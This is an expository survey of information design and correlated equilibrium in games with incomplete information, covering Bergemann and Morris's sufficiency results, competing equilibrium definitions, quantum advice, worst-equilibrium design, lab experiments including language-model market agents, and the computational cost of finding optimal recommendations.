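An outcome is a joint distribution of the state and the players' actions. Bergemann and Morris prove that, in every game, the set of outcomes an omniscient mediator can attain shrinks when the players have better private information. "Better" is hard to define with several players, because each player's signal also carries information about the others' signals.

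Their answer is a condition called individual sufficiency. Suppose each player receives one signal from each of two information structures. The first structure is individually sufficient for the second if we can link the signals so that a player who knows their first signal learns nothing more from their second about the state or the other players' signals.

For a single firm, a signal that is right 80 percent of the time is sufficient for one that is right 70 percent of the time. Reversing the better signal with probability 1/6 produces a signal that is right $0.8 \times 5/6 + 0.2 \times 1/6 = 70$ percent of the time, and a firm that knows the better signal learns nothing more from the noisier one.

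Better information shrinks the set of attainable outcomes because the mediator can simulate that information when the players lack it. Suppose a rule is obedient when the players have the better signals. If they have only the worse ones, the mediator can draw a better signal for each player, with the right probabilities given the state and the worse signals, apply the rule to these draws, and pass on only the recommendations. Each player would obey if they knew their better signal, whatever it was, so they also obey without knowing it. Every outcome attainable with the better signals is therefore attainable with the worse ones. Bergemann and Morris also prove the converse. If one information structure isn't individually sufficient for another, then some game has an outcome that is attainable under the first and not under the second.

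With one player, the condition reduces to an ordering of signals that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the early 1950s. He showed that adding noise to one signal can reproduce another if and only if, in every decision problem, an agent with the first signal can achieve every outcome that an agent with the second can. Bergemann and Morris add a third equivalent statement, that an adviser always has fewer obedient outcomes to choose from when the agent has the first signal. Better information therefore lets an agent achieve more alone while limiting what an adviser can make the agent do.

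With several players, individual sufficiency doesn't depend on how much the players know jointly. The two cards together reveal the state, but each firm always thinks the market is equally likely to be good or bad, and both know this. An omniscient mediator can therefore achieve the same outcomes as if the firms had no information.

### Five definitions of correlated equilibrium

Forges showed in *Five legitimate definitions of correlated equilibrium in games with incomplete informations* (1993) that several definitions extending correlated equilibrium to games with private information are not equivalent. In all of them, the mediator knows nothing about the state beyond what the players' types reveal, so $\sigma(a \mid t,\theta)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$. Bergemann and Morris call this condition join feasibility. The definitions differ in their other conditions.

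| Definition | What the mediator does | Conditions besides join feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian solution | Observes all the types | Obedience |
| Belief-invariant Bayesian solution | Observes all the types, but tells no player anything about the others' types | Obedience and belief invariance |
| Agent normal form correlated equilibrium | Draws lists without knowing the types, and each type sees only its own entry | Obedience, and the rule must come from lists |
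| Communication equilibrium | Asks the players for their types | Incentive compatibility |
| Strategic form correlated equilibrium | Draws lists without knowing the types, and each player sees a whole list | Obedience after seeing the whole list |

The name "agent normal form" comes from treating each type of a player as a separate agent who hears only one recommendation.

Every strategic form correlated equilibrium is both an agent normal form correlated equilibrium and a communication equilibrium. Every agent normal form correlated equilibrium is a belief-invariant Bayesian solution, and belief-invariant Bayesian solutions and communication equilibria are all Bayesian solutions. Forges's examples show that no other inclusions hold in general. *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006) re-examines some of the definitions because of a mistake in the 1993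 paper.

In the card game, the rule "both invest if the colors match" satisfies some of the definitions but not others. It is always a Bayesian solution. It is a communication equilibrium when each firm gains from the other's investment, but not when the firms compete, because of the double deviation. It is never belief invariant, because a firm told to invest learns the color of the other firm's card.

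Bayes correlated equilibrium requires obedience and drops join feasibility, so the mediator can have information that no player has. We can drop join feasibility in the other two cases as well:

| How the mediator learns the types | No information of its own | Can also condition on the state |
|---|---|---|
| Observes them | Bayesian solution | Bayes correlated equilibrium |
| Asks for them | Communication equilibrium | Information design with elicitation |
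| Neither | Strategic form correlated equilibrium | Information design without elicitation |

### Belief invariance

A rule is belief invariant if the probability that a player hears a given recommendation depends only on that player's own type. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, write this as

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma\big((a_i,a_{-i}) \mid t,\theta\big) = \sigma_i(a_i \mid t_i).$$

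Under a belief-invariant rule, a player learns nothing new about the state or the other players' types from their recommendation, but it can still be correlated with the others' recommendations. In the version of chicken where both players know the payoffs, every rule in which the mediator ignores the payoffs is belief invariant.

It is odd to require that a mediator's recommendations leave the players' beliefs about the state unchanged, since, as Bergemann and Morris point out, a mediator that can base its recommendations on the state has no obvious reason to avoid changing those beliefs. They argue that the condition is right for an analyst who wants to know what follows if players share a prior, and everyone knows that everyone is rational and what everyone believes. Forges, by contrast, had found that the agent normal form correlated equilibrium fits Aumann's framework, which derives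 correlated equilibrium from rationality and a common prior.

Ui (2025) considers an analyst who knows roughly what the players believe but not what else they might use to coordinate. A belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium allows for any such coordination. Ui calls such an equilibrium robust if every similar game has an equilibrium close to it. The paper shows that in some games where players want to match each other's actions, a robust equilibrium needs no correlation beyond the players' types.

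The next game shows how much a belief-invariant mediator can do. Two players each privately and independently get 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each then shows a coin as heads or tails. If both numbers are 1, the players win when their coins differ. Otherwise, they win when the coins match. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they win and 0 if they lose.

Without help, the players can win at most 75 percent of the time, which they can do by always showing heads. To win every time, their choices would have to differ for 1 and 1 and match in the other three cases, which is impossible. Drawing lists at random doesn't help, because each pair of lists loses in at least one of the four cases.

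A mediator that knows both numbers can toss a coin, tell player 1 the result, and tell player 2 the opposite result if both numbers are 1 and the same result otherwise. The players then always win. Each player hears "heads" half the time whatever the other's number is, so neither learns anything about the other's number. This rule is belief invariant, but no mediator could carry it out with lists.

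### Quantum advice

Physicists call this the CHSH game, after the initials of the four people who proposed the underlying experiment. Two players who share a pair of entangled particles can win it about 85 percent of the time. Each player measures their own particle in a way that depends on their number, then uses the result to choose a side of the coin. Measuring one particle sends no message to the other player, so the players' choices are belief invariant. Quantum advice can therefore achieve more than the lists of a strategic form correlated equilibrium, but no more than a belief-invariant mediator.

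Wang, Scarpa and Winter (2026) prove in *Playing Bayesian games better with separable quantum states than with any classical* that quantum advice can help even without entanglement. In one of their games, player 1 chooses a number instead of receiving one, and also chooses a side of the coin. Player 2 still receives a number and shows a side of the coin, but also guesses player 1's number. Both still get 1 for winning the CHSH game. If the guess is right, player 1 also loses 1 and player 2 gains 1/2. If it is wrong, player 1 gains 1 and player 2 loses 1/2.

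Player 1 now has to choose the number at random and keep it secret. Any list that would help the players win more than 75 percent of the time also gives player 2 information about player 1's number, which player 2 would use to guess it, so the best average payoff from lists is 0.75. A quantum mediator can instead draw player 1's number and side of the coin, and send player 2 a single particle prepared according to both. Player 2 can measure the particle to find out which side to show, but no measurement reveals player 1's number. The average payoff is then about 0.85. The mediator can prepare the particle using ordinary random draws, which is much easier than distributing entangled particles.

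Wang and colleagues count eleven notions of correlated equilibrium in games with private information, though the number depends on how finely one divides them. In *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, Milchtaich (2014) sorts mechanisms by whether their messages depend on the players' types, whether the messages are correlated, and whether they are random. This sorting gives at least 14 classes of correlated equilibrium outcomes and at least 15 of communication equilibrium outcomes, compared with three when everyone knows the payoffs.

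## Will players follow the recommendations?

Following an obedient rule is an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. Players who expect each other to ignore the mediator, or to do the opposite of what it recommends, may be right to do the same.

### Other equilibria under the same rule

In chicken, each player gets 6 if both yield and 0 if both push ahead. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 8. The best obedient rule tells both players to yield with probability 0.2, only the first to yield with probability 0.4, and only the second to yield with probability 0.4.

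If player 1 ignores the recommendations, player 2 learns nothing useful from them and can ignore them too. The players can then play any of the game's Nash equilibria, whatever the mediator sends.

Both players doing the opposite of what they hear is also an equilibrium. A player who hears "push ahead" knows that the other heard "yield" and will therefore push ahead, so yielding is better. A player who hears "yield" thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other heard "push ahead" and will therefore yield. Pushing ahead then gives an expected payoff of $8 \times \tfrac23 = 5.33$, compared with 4.33 from yielding.

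| What the players do | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Follow the recommendations | 9.6 |
| Ignore them, and the same player always pushes ahead | 9 |
| Do the opposite | 7.2 |
| Ignore them and randomize independently | 5.33 |

Doing the opposite of the recommendation is, in one respect, a sturdier equilibrium than obeying it. If players expect each other to do the opposite, each strictly prefers to do so after either recommendation, while a player told to yield in the obedient equilibrium is only indifferent. The economist Indrajit Ray published an example with an equilibrium of this kind in 2002.

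### Whitmeyer's theorem

A mediator who worries about this could send richer messages than recommendations, and Whitmeyer works out when that can help. Suppose the mediator judges a rule by the set of payoffs the rule might give the mediator, one for each equilibrium. An optimist looks only at the best payoff, a pessimist looks only at the worst, and others might average the two. Whitmeyer assumes only that the judgment lies between the worst payoff and the best, and that it changes little when the set changes little.

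The theorem is that when payoffs are uncertain, a mediator can restrict itself to obedient recommendations in every game without losing anything if and only if it is an optimist. We saw earlier why an optimist loses nothing. The proof that any other mediator can lose something uses a game in which recommendations alone leave a harmful equilibrium that one extra piece of information removes.

In the simplest version, two players each choose left or right. Each has a target, equally likely to be left or right. A fair coin toss makes one player the leader and the other the follower. The players know neither their targets nor their roles. Their payoffs are as follows.

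| Payoffs (leader, follower) | Follower picks own target | Follower picks the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks own target | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Leader picks the other action | −1, −2 | −1, 1 |

The leader wants to hit the target whatever the follower does, while the follower wants to hit if the leader hits and miss if the leader misses. Suppose the mediator gets 1 if both hit, 0 if both miss and −1/2 if only one hits. To get 1, it has to recommend each player's target.

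A player who hears only "left" doesn't know their role, so they average their payoffs over the two roles. If both players hit or both miss, each expects 0. If only one hits, each expects −1. Each player therefore wants to hit if the other hits and miss if the other misses. In equilibrium, the players can both obey or both do the opposite, and their payoffs are the same either way. The mediator gets 1 if they obey and 0 if they do the opposite. In a third equilibrium, each player hits or misses with equal probability, and the mediator again gets 0 on average.

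If the mediator also announces who leads, the leader picks the target regardless of what the follower does. The follower knows this and picks the target too, because 0 is better than −1. This is the only equilibrium, so the mediator is sure to get 1. Recommendations alone can't guarantee this, because the mediator has only two words, "left" and "right", and needs both to identify the targets, which leaves no way to indicate who leads.

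An optimistic mediator gains nothing from the announcement, since the best payoff is 1 with or without it. A mediator who averages the best and worst payoffs would value bare recommendations at 1/2 and the announcement at 1. To cover every other attitude, Whitmeyer extends the game to any number of actions arranged in a circle, where both players can miss by the same number of steps. The proof can then produce any finite set of equilibrium payoffs, including one that a given mediator values at less than the best payoff in the set.

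Telling players more than they will use adds obedience constraints. Here the extra constraints rule out the equilibria the mediator doesn't want and preserve the one it does.

The theorem describes what a mediator can rely on in every game, but in many particular games a mediator may lose nothing by being cautious. The theorem also treats all equilibria as equally plausible, although a player who hears "left" may well expect others to take their own recommendations literally.

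### Known payoffs

If everyone knows the payoffs, a pessimistic mediator, who expects the players to choose the equilibrium that is worst for the mediator, also loses nothing by sending only recommendations. The players can always ignore the messages and play the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the mediator, so no device can guarantee more than that equilibrium gives. In chicken, a pessimist who wants the highest total payoff can guarantee at most 5.33. The mediator can achieve this by drawing each player's recommendation independently with the Nash probabilities, because the recommendations then give the players no information.

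When payoffs are uncertain, the players can't always ignore a message. In the target game, a player who learns that they are the leader will act on it even if everyone else ignores the mediator. Information about payoffs can therefore remove bad equilibria, but a signal that only coordinates the players can't remove any of the game's Nash equilibria.

Some mediators between the optimist and the pessimist are also safe with recommendations when payoffs are known. Whitmeyer adds the assumption that a mediator never judges a device worse because its payoff rises for every action profile. Recommendations are then always enough if and only if the mediator's judgment of a set of payoffs $S$ has the form

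$$\mathcal{V}(S) = \max\{\min S,\; h(\max S)\},$$

where $h$ is a continuous, increasing function with $h(b) \le b$, and may also take the value $-\infty$. For example, a mediator might take the best payoff, subtract a fixed penalty for risk, and use the worst payoff instead if that is higher. An average of the best and worst payoffs doesn't fit the formula, because raising the worst payoff always raises the average. For a mediator like that, Whitmeyer constructs a three-player game in which richer messages do better.

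In Ray's version of chicken, a player should push ahead unless the other does so at least 75 percent of the time. Suppose the mediator recommends that both push ahead with probability 1/8 and recommends each unequal pair with probability 7/16. When a player hears "push ahead", there is a 7/9 (about 78 percent) chance that the other heard "yield". If the other does the opposite of what they hear, yielding is best, so it is an equilibrium for both players to do the opposite of their recommendations.

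With probability 1/7, the richer device tells both players that no recommendations are coming, and they play the Nash equilibrium in which player 1 yields and player 2 pushes ahead. Otherwise, it sends private recommendations with slightly different probabilities, so that each action profile is still as likely as before if the players obey. But when player 2 hears "push ahead", he now thinks there is only a 70 percent chance that player 1 heard "yield". The equilibrium of opposites requires at least 75 percent, so it disappears. Whitmeyer then adds a third player, whose reaction to the first two makes that equilibrium bad for the mediator.

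### Designing for the worst equilibrium

When payoffs are uncertain, a pessimistic mediator has to choose information that makes the worst equilibrium as good as possible. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, in *On Information Design in Games* (2020), found the best information for an investment game under this assumption. Zeng's *Persuasion of interacting receivers* gives an example. Two firms with slightly different payoffs again decide whether to invest in a market that is equally likely to be good or bad, and the mediator wants as many of them as possible to invest.

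| Payoff from investing | Good market | Bad market |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1, if firm 2 also invests | 5 | −4 |
| Firm 1, alone | 2 | −7 |
| Firm 2, if firm 1 also invests | 4 | −5 |
| Firm 2, alone | 1 | −8 |

An optimistic mediator would always recommend that firm 1 invest, and would recommend that firm 2 invest in every good market and in 80 percent of bad ones, the highest share at which firm 2 will still follow the recommendation. If the firms obey, an average of 1.9 firms invest. But firm 1 would lose money on average by investing alone, and so would firm 2 after hearing "invest", so it is also an equilibrium for neither firm to invest.

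The pessimist's best rule uses two messages that both mean "invest", which we can call "strong" and "weak".

| Firm 1 hears | Firm 2 hears | Probability in a good market | Probability in a bad market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 7/9 | 2/9 |
| Weak | Strong | 2/9 | 1/36 |
| Weak | Weak | 0 | 1/4 |
| Stay out | Stay out | 0 | 1/2 |

Some firms are exactly indifferent with these numbers, so the mediator makes the first two probabilities in the last column slightly smaller. We can then work out what the firms do, step by step:

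1. Firm 1 invests after "strong", because the market is good with probability just over 7/9, and at 7/9 it would break even by investing alone.
2. Firm 2 invests after "strong" for the same reason, with a probability of just over 8/9.
3. Firm 2 invests after "weak", even if it expects firm 1 to invest only after "strong". Its expected payoff is proportional to $4 \times \tfrac79 - 5 \times \tfrac29 - 8 \times \tfrac14 = 0$, and the adjustment makes it slightly positive.
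4. Firm 1 invests after "weak", because it now knows that firm 2 invests after either message. The corresponding sum is $5 \times \tfrac29 - 4 \times \big(\tfrac1{36} + \tfrac14\big) = 0$, which the adjustment again makes positive.

In the only equilibrium, both firms therefore invest in every good market and almost half of the bad ones. If the mediator replaced "strong" and "weak" with "invest", obeying would still be an equilibrium, but so would both firms staying out, because neither would be confident enough to invest alone.

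| What the mediator does | Firms investing in the best equilibrium | In the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the state | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the optimist's recommendations | 1.9 | 0 |
| Sends "invest" in good markets and half of bad ones | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sends "strong" and "weak" as above | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Zeng finds general conditions under which a mediator can reduce its messages to a recommended action plus a category for the player's beliefs, without changing the outcome. In the example, "strong" means "invest, because you're sure enough to do it alone", and "weak" means "invest, because the other firm probably will".

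A mediator that can choose the equilibrium may still need such categories when players care directly about their beliefs. In another of Zeng's examples, a player considers the probability that the other player is generous, with a cutoff of 0.5, and the probability of a certain state, with a cutoff of 0.8. The player is generous only if both probabilities are high enough or both are low enough. One message gives the player the probabilities (1, 0.8) and another gives (0.5, 0.5), and the player is generous after both. If the mediator merges the messages, the probabilities become about (0.54, 0.52), and the player is selfish. The usual argument for merging messages assumes that players maximize an expected payoff, which this player does not do.

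### A longer chain of messages

In the firms' example, step 4 depends on step 3, which depends on step 1. Bergemann and Morris describe a version with infinitely many steps, based on a 1989 argument by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. If both firms invest, each gains $x$, a number between 0 and 1. A firm that invests alone loses 1, except that firm 1 still gains $x$ if the market is good. The market is good with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and only firm 1 knows whether it is.

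A mediator who could choose the equilibrium would not need to do anything here, because both firms always investing is already an equilibrium. A mediator who expects the worst equilibrium has to build up the firms' confidence. It draws the number 1 exactly when the market is good. In a bad market, it draws a whole number from 2 upward, or no number. Each number is slightly less than $x$ times as likely as the one before it.

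Firm 1 learns only whether the number is 1, in the pair 2–3, in the pair 4–5, and so on. Firm 2 learns whether it is in the pair 1–2, in the pair 3–4, and so on. A firm that learns a pair therefore thinks that the lower number is more likely, with a probability just above $1/(1+x)$. If the other firm invests at the lower number, investing is worthwhile, because

$$\frac{1}{1+x} \times x - \frac{x}{1+x} \times 1 = 0$$

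at exactly that probability.

When the number is 1, firm 1 knows that the market is good and invests. Firm 2, on seeing the pair 1–2, thinks that firm 1 has probably seen the 1, so it invests too. Firm 1, on seeing 2–3, thinks that firm 2 has probably seen 1–2, so it invests even though it knows the market is bad. The same reasoning applies at every later number. Both firms therefore invest with a total probability close to

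$$\varepsilon(1 + x + x^2 + \dots) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-x}.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $x = 0.5$, this is 0.2, twice the probability of a good market. The best public signal gets both firms to invest with probability only $\varepsilon(1+x) = 0.15$, since it can use just the first two numbers. The economists Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris showed that when $\varepsilon$ is small, no information can guarantee that both firms invest with probability above $\varepsilon/(1-x)$. If $x$ is above 1, the mediator can get both firms to invest with certainty.

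### Sequential obedience

We can replace these chains with a condition on the recommendations, called sequential obedience. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) use it to study what a mediator can guarantee when each player has two actions and is more willing to take the higher one if others do. The mediator draws an imaginary order in which players switch to the higher action. Each player must be willing to switch if only the players before them have switched, on average over the places they might have in the order.

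Sequential obedience is a stronger requirement than ordinary obedience, as *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) shows with a three-player example. The difference also appears with two firms that know the market is bad, where a firm loses 1 by investing alone and gains 0.2 if both invest. The recommendation that both invest is obedient. But if each firm is equally likely to be first or second, its average payoff from investing is $(-1 + 0.2)/2 = -0.4$, so the recommendation isn't sequentially obedient. If both investing paid each firm $x$, the average would be $(x-1)/2$, which is why a pessimist can get the firms in the previous example to invest with certainty once $x$ is above 1.

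Morris and colleagues also show that in a class of these games, a pessimist does best when all the players take the same action, as both firms do in the two examples above. The mediator still has to tell the players different things, because each step in the chain relies on one player being more confident than another.

Bank regulators face a problem like this when they design stress tests to prevent runs. If regulators could choose the equilibrium, they could publish everything and count on depositors to stay. Bergemann and Morris point out that the design of the test matters only because regulators fear that depositors will run whenever running is an equilibrium.

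### Recommendations in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people follow recommendations that no player gains by ignoring if the others follow theirs, mostly with versions of chicken. In *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) used a game in which both players get 39 if both yield and 3 if both push ahead. If only one yields, that player gets 9 and the other gets 48. They privately recommended that both yield with probability 0.25, and that only the first or only the second yield with probability 0.375 each. Following these recommendations gives each player 31.1 on average, compared with 20.4 if they randomize independently as in the Nash equilibrium.

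Subjects followed the recommendations about 80 percent of the time. They earned more than in the independent equilibrium but less than if everyone had followed them. Cason and Sharma concluded that players often reject recommendations. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) call this reading somewhat pessimistic in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*.

Even a little doubt about whether the other player will obey can make disobedience rational. If the other is sure to obey, a player told to yield expects them to push ahead with probability 0.6, which makes yielding and pushing ahead equally good. If the other obeys only 80 percent of the time, the probability falls to $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$, and pushing ahead is better.

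Cason and Sharma tested this explanation by having subjects play against robots that always followed their recommendations. The subjects then followed their own recommendations too, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Their earlier reluctance therefore came from doubt about what the other player would do, not from concern about who earned what.

Duffy and Feltovich wanted to know whether people follow recommendations out of obedience or because doing so leads to good payoffs. They recruited 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, to play 40 rounds of chicken with changing partners. In 20 of the rounds, the subjects received private recommendations, which the instructions said were optional, and knew the probabilities used to generate them. Each player got 7 if both yielded and 0 if both pushed ahead. If only one yielded, that player got 3 and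 the other got 9.

Each subject saw one of four rules:

- The "good" rule recommends both yielding and each of the unequal pairs with equal probability.
- The "Nash" rule recommends each unequal pair half the time.
- The "bad" rule recommends each unequal pair with probability 0.4 and both pushing ahead with probability 0.2. It is obedient, but the players would do better on average in any of the game's Nash equilibria.
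- The "very good" rule recommends both yielding 80 percent of the time and each unequal pair 10 percent of the time. It would give the highest payoffs, but it isn't obedient, because a player who hears "yield" does better by pushing ahead.

The table compares how often subjects followed each rule with how often their choices would have matched it if they had ignored it and randomized as in the Nash equilibrium.

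| Rule | Payoff if everyone follows | Followed | Followed by chance | Payoff subjects earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

Without recommendations, subjects earned 5.39 on average and played roughly as in the independent Nash equilibrium. Their choices were no more correlated than chance would produce.

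Subjects followed the good and Nash rules much more often than chance, but made little use of the bad and very good ones. Under the very good rule, they obeyed "yield" about 75 percent of the time at first and only a little over half the time by the end. Their overall pattern of play was no different from play without recommendations. They therefore weren't simply trying to please the experimenters or aiming for the highest payoffs. But the bad rule satisfies the obedience condition just as the good one does, so satisfying that condition wasn't enough to get subjects to follow a rule.

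We can see why by working out a subject's best choice given how often the others followed. In this game, yielding is better if the other player pushes ahead at least 40 percent of the time. Under the good rule, a player who heard "yield" faced a partner who pushed ahead about 50 percent of the time, and one who heard "push ahead" faced a partner who did so about 27 percent of the time, so following was best in both cases. Under the bad rule, a player who heard "push ahead" faced a partner who pushed ahead about 40.5 percent of the time, so yielding was slightly better. Consistent with this calculation, subjects who followed the good and Nash rules more often did better, while subjects under the bad rule gained nothing by following "push ahead".

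Once many players disobey, disobeying can become sensible for the rest. The reverse also holds to some extent, since subjects were more likely to follow recommendations if doing so had worked for them in earlier rounds. But past success explained only a small part of their behavior.

The good rule changed what people did, but average earnings didn't differ significantly between the four rules. With a quarter of players ignoring the recommendations, the group missed most of the gain that the theory predicts.

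### Persuading two people at once

Subjects in these experiments knew the payoffs, so they could learn only about each other from the recommendations. Ziegler's *Persuading an audience* (2023) may be the first test of the obedience constraints when the mediator also has information about the state. Pairs of subjects played Bergemann and Morris's investment game. Depending on the treatment, each subject's investment made the other's more or less profitable. A computer sent either public or private recommendations, and Ziegler varied how often it recommended investing in a bad market.

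When the recommendations were obedient, subjects followed 78 to 90 percent of them, depending on how often they were misleading. When the computer recommended investing in bad markets so often that the recommendations were no longer obedient, subjects followed 66 percent. The obedience constraint therefore predicts the direction of the change well, but compliance falls gradually, whereas in theory players should follow every obedient recommendation and a slight change in the rule can make them stop.

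The theory was less successful at predicting whether public or private recommendations work better. When the subjects' investments helped each other, public recommendations worked better, as predicted, but by a wider margin than expected. When the investments hurt each other, private recommendations should have worked better, but the two did equally well. In our earlier example of this case, private recommendations were only slightly better than public ones, so their advantage could easily disappear.

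Ziegler gives two reasons for the result. The first is that private recommendations are harder to think about, because a player has to guess what the other has heard. Subjects responded to them less consistently, which made following them less attractive for their partners. The second is that subjects expected others to follow private recommendations less often than public ones.

The second reason is how people react to bad advice. When the computer misled one player with a private message and told the other to stay out, the misled player invested less in later rounds. Subjects didn't cut back after misleading public advice, which treated both players equally badly. In the theory, being misled should have no effect on later play, because the players already know how often the mediator will mislead them.

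In a second experiment, other subjects took over as mediator and earned more when the receivers invested more. The mediators chose public messages in 55 percent of rounds, and more often when the receivers' investments helped each other. Most misled the receivers at least as often as the theoretical optimum allows, and they underestimated how much this would reduce compliance. The receivers followed advice from people only slightly less often than advice from the computer.

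### Trust, habit and commitment

In other experiments, people's response to a recommendation also depended on things that the obedience condition leaves out. In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022), 33 participants received route recommendations in 100 rounds of a game with three routes and five possible states of the roads. The rule was obedient and would have reduced total travel costs by about 13 percent if everyone had followed it. The screen also showed a rating, which started at 2.5 and could go up to 5. Participants followed the recommendations more often when the rating was higher, with fitted compliance rising from about 39 percent at a rating of 2.5 to close to 100 percent at 5. In the theory, players who know the rule need no rating, but drivers may rely on one if they can't check the rule themselves.

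*Coordination via correlation* studies two players who want to make the same choice but disagree about which is better. The subjects could learn to use a signal that didn't recommend an action. But those who always played with the same partner tended to ignore the signal and take turns.

Asking players to commit to the advice before hearing it keeps them from changing their minds afterward, but they may refuse to commit. In *Nash Versus Coarse Correlation* (2020), subjects could commit to a random device that would pay more on average than the game's Nash equilibrium. They generally declined and played the Nash equilibrium instead. The paper explains this as a preference for the less risky equilibrium over the one with the higher payoff.

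Players may also lie to the mediator. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had pairs of subjects negotiate over a resource. Each subject knew their own strength, which would determine the payoffs if negotiations broke down. Subjects were more honest about their strength with a mediator than with each other, but they didn't reach peace more often, even when a computer carried out the mediation plan that should work best in theory. That plan has several equilibria, and a little lying is enough to upset the most peaceful one.

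### Language models as players

Software agents now trade and negotiate for people, so a mediator may also have to predict how these agents will respond. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in three kinds of market and varied how much each agent knew about the other side. Some agents knew only their own values, some also knew how the others ranked the goods or how the traders compared, and some knew everyone's exact values. The agents received information but no recommended actions, so the study measured their response to signals rather than their obedience.

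In one of the markets, three buyers and three sellers each named a price simultaneously. When the agents knew everyone's exact values instead of only the rankings, the share of possible gains from trade they achieved fell from 95 to 64 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97 to 62 percent for Grok 4.7. Agents with exact information tried to get a better deal, so buyers offered less than sellers demanded and worthwhile trades fell through. More information can also hurt everyone in games between rational players, but here the effect depended on the model too. When two agents exchanged goods, exact information lowered the total gains of GPT-6 Sol from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 from 72 to 86 percent. A mediator who designed messages for one model could therefore get a very different result with another.

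## How hard is it to compute the best recommendations?

A mediator who knows the payoffs and the prior can find the best obedient rule by solving a linear program. With two firms and two states, the program can be solved in a few lines of algebra, but it grows quickly with the number of players.

### The size of the program

Suppose there are $n$ players with $m$ actions each, $K$ states and no types. A rule gives a probability to each of the $m^n$ action profiles in each state, so the program has $K m^n$ unknowns. The probabilities must add up to 1 in each state, and each player has an obedience condition for every pair of a recommended action and an alternative. That makes $K + n\,m(m-1)$ constraints, besides the requirement that no probability is negative. With two states and two actions, the numbers are:

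| Players | Probabilities | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 22 |
| 30 | 2,147,483,648 | 62 |

Storing the probabilities for 30 players takes about 17 gigabytes, and storing the payoff differences in the obedience conditions takes about 30 times as much. A third state would increase the number of unknowns by half, and a 31st player would double it. If players also have private information, with two possible types each, the mediator needs a separate set of probabilities for each of the $2^n$ combinations of types.

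The number of constraints stays small, so the counting argument that limits how many states need a randomized recommendation applies here too. It shows that, for 30 players, some best rule has at most 62 nonzero probabilities out of two billion. Such a rule is short to write down, but finding which probabilities should be nonzero is hard.

A full table of the players' payoffs would be even longer than the list of probabilities, so nobody could write down an arbitrary game with 30 players. It is more useful to ask whether a game with a short description can also be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also give polynomial-time methods for a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve that fast.

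### Interchangeable players

Suppose 30 firms are exactly alike, and the agency cares only about how many of them invest. By convexity, the agency can restrict itself to rules that choose a number of firms $k$ and then pick which ones at random. Let $\sigma(k \mid \theta)$ be the probability of choosing $k$ in state $\theta$, and let $u(k,\theta)$ be what a firm earns by investing when $k$ firms invest in total. A firm hears "invest" with probability $k/30$, so it obeys if

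$$\sum_\theta \psi(\theta) \sum_{k=0}^{30} \frac{k}{30}\,\sigma(k \mid \theta)\,u(k,\theta) \ge 0.$$

There is one similar condition for "stay out". The program now has 62 unknowns and four constraints.

If the firms fall into three groups of ten, the agency chooses a number from 0 to 10 for each group, which gives $11^3 = 1{,}331$ combinations per state. Shaki and colleagues use this idea for games in which players affect each other's payoffs. They also let several players deviate together, and recommending actions may not be enough to prevent this. In their example, the state is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and two players each choose A, B or C. Both get 1 if both choose A. If one chooses B and the other C, one of them gets 10 and the other 0, depending on the state. Any other combination gives both −1. If the mediator only recommends A, the players expect 5 each from switching to B and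 C together. If it also reveals the state, one of them knows they would get 0 and refuses to switch.

Shaki and colleagues prove that the mediator can find the best rule in polynomial time if the numbers of groups, actions and joint deviators are all fixed, whether messages are public, semi-private or private. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard in all three cases if the number of joint deviators can grow with the game. They report no measured running times.

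### Finding a correlated equilibrium in a large game

Payoffs can also be described briefly when each player interacts with only a few others. If each of 30 players has two actions and cares only about their own action and those of three neighbors, 16 numbers describe each player's payoffs and 480 describe the whole game. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed how to compute a correlated equilibrium of such a game without listing its roughly one billion action profiles.

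Their method works on the dual program, which has an unknown for each constraint of the original and a constraint for each of its unknowns. Here the unknowns are numbers $y_i(a_i,a_i') \ge 0$, one for each obedience condition, and they have to satisfy

$$\sum_i \sum_{a_i'} y_i(a_i,a_i')\,\big[u_i(a) - u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big] \le -1 \quad \text{for every action profile } a.$$

No such numbers exist. If we weight these inequalities by the probabilities of a correlated equilibrium and add them up, obedience makes the left side at least 0, while the right side is −1. The method tries to solve the system anyway, using the ellipsoid algorithm:

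1. Start with a region large enough to contain any solution.
2. Take the $y$ at its center and find an inequality that it violates.
3. Discard the part of the region that this inequality rules out, and enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid.
4. Repeat until the region is too small to contain a solution.

Because the search is bound to fail, the method has the name "ellipsoid against hope". Its purpose is to collect the violated inequalities.

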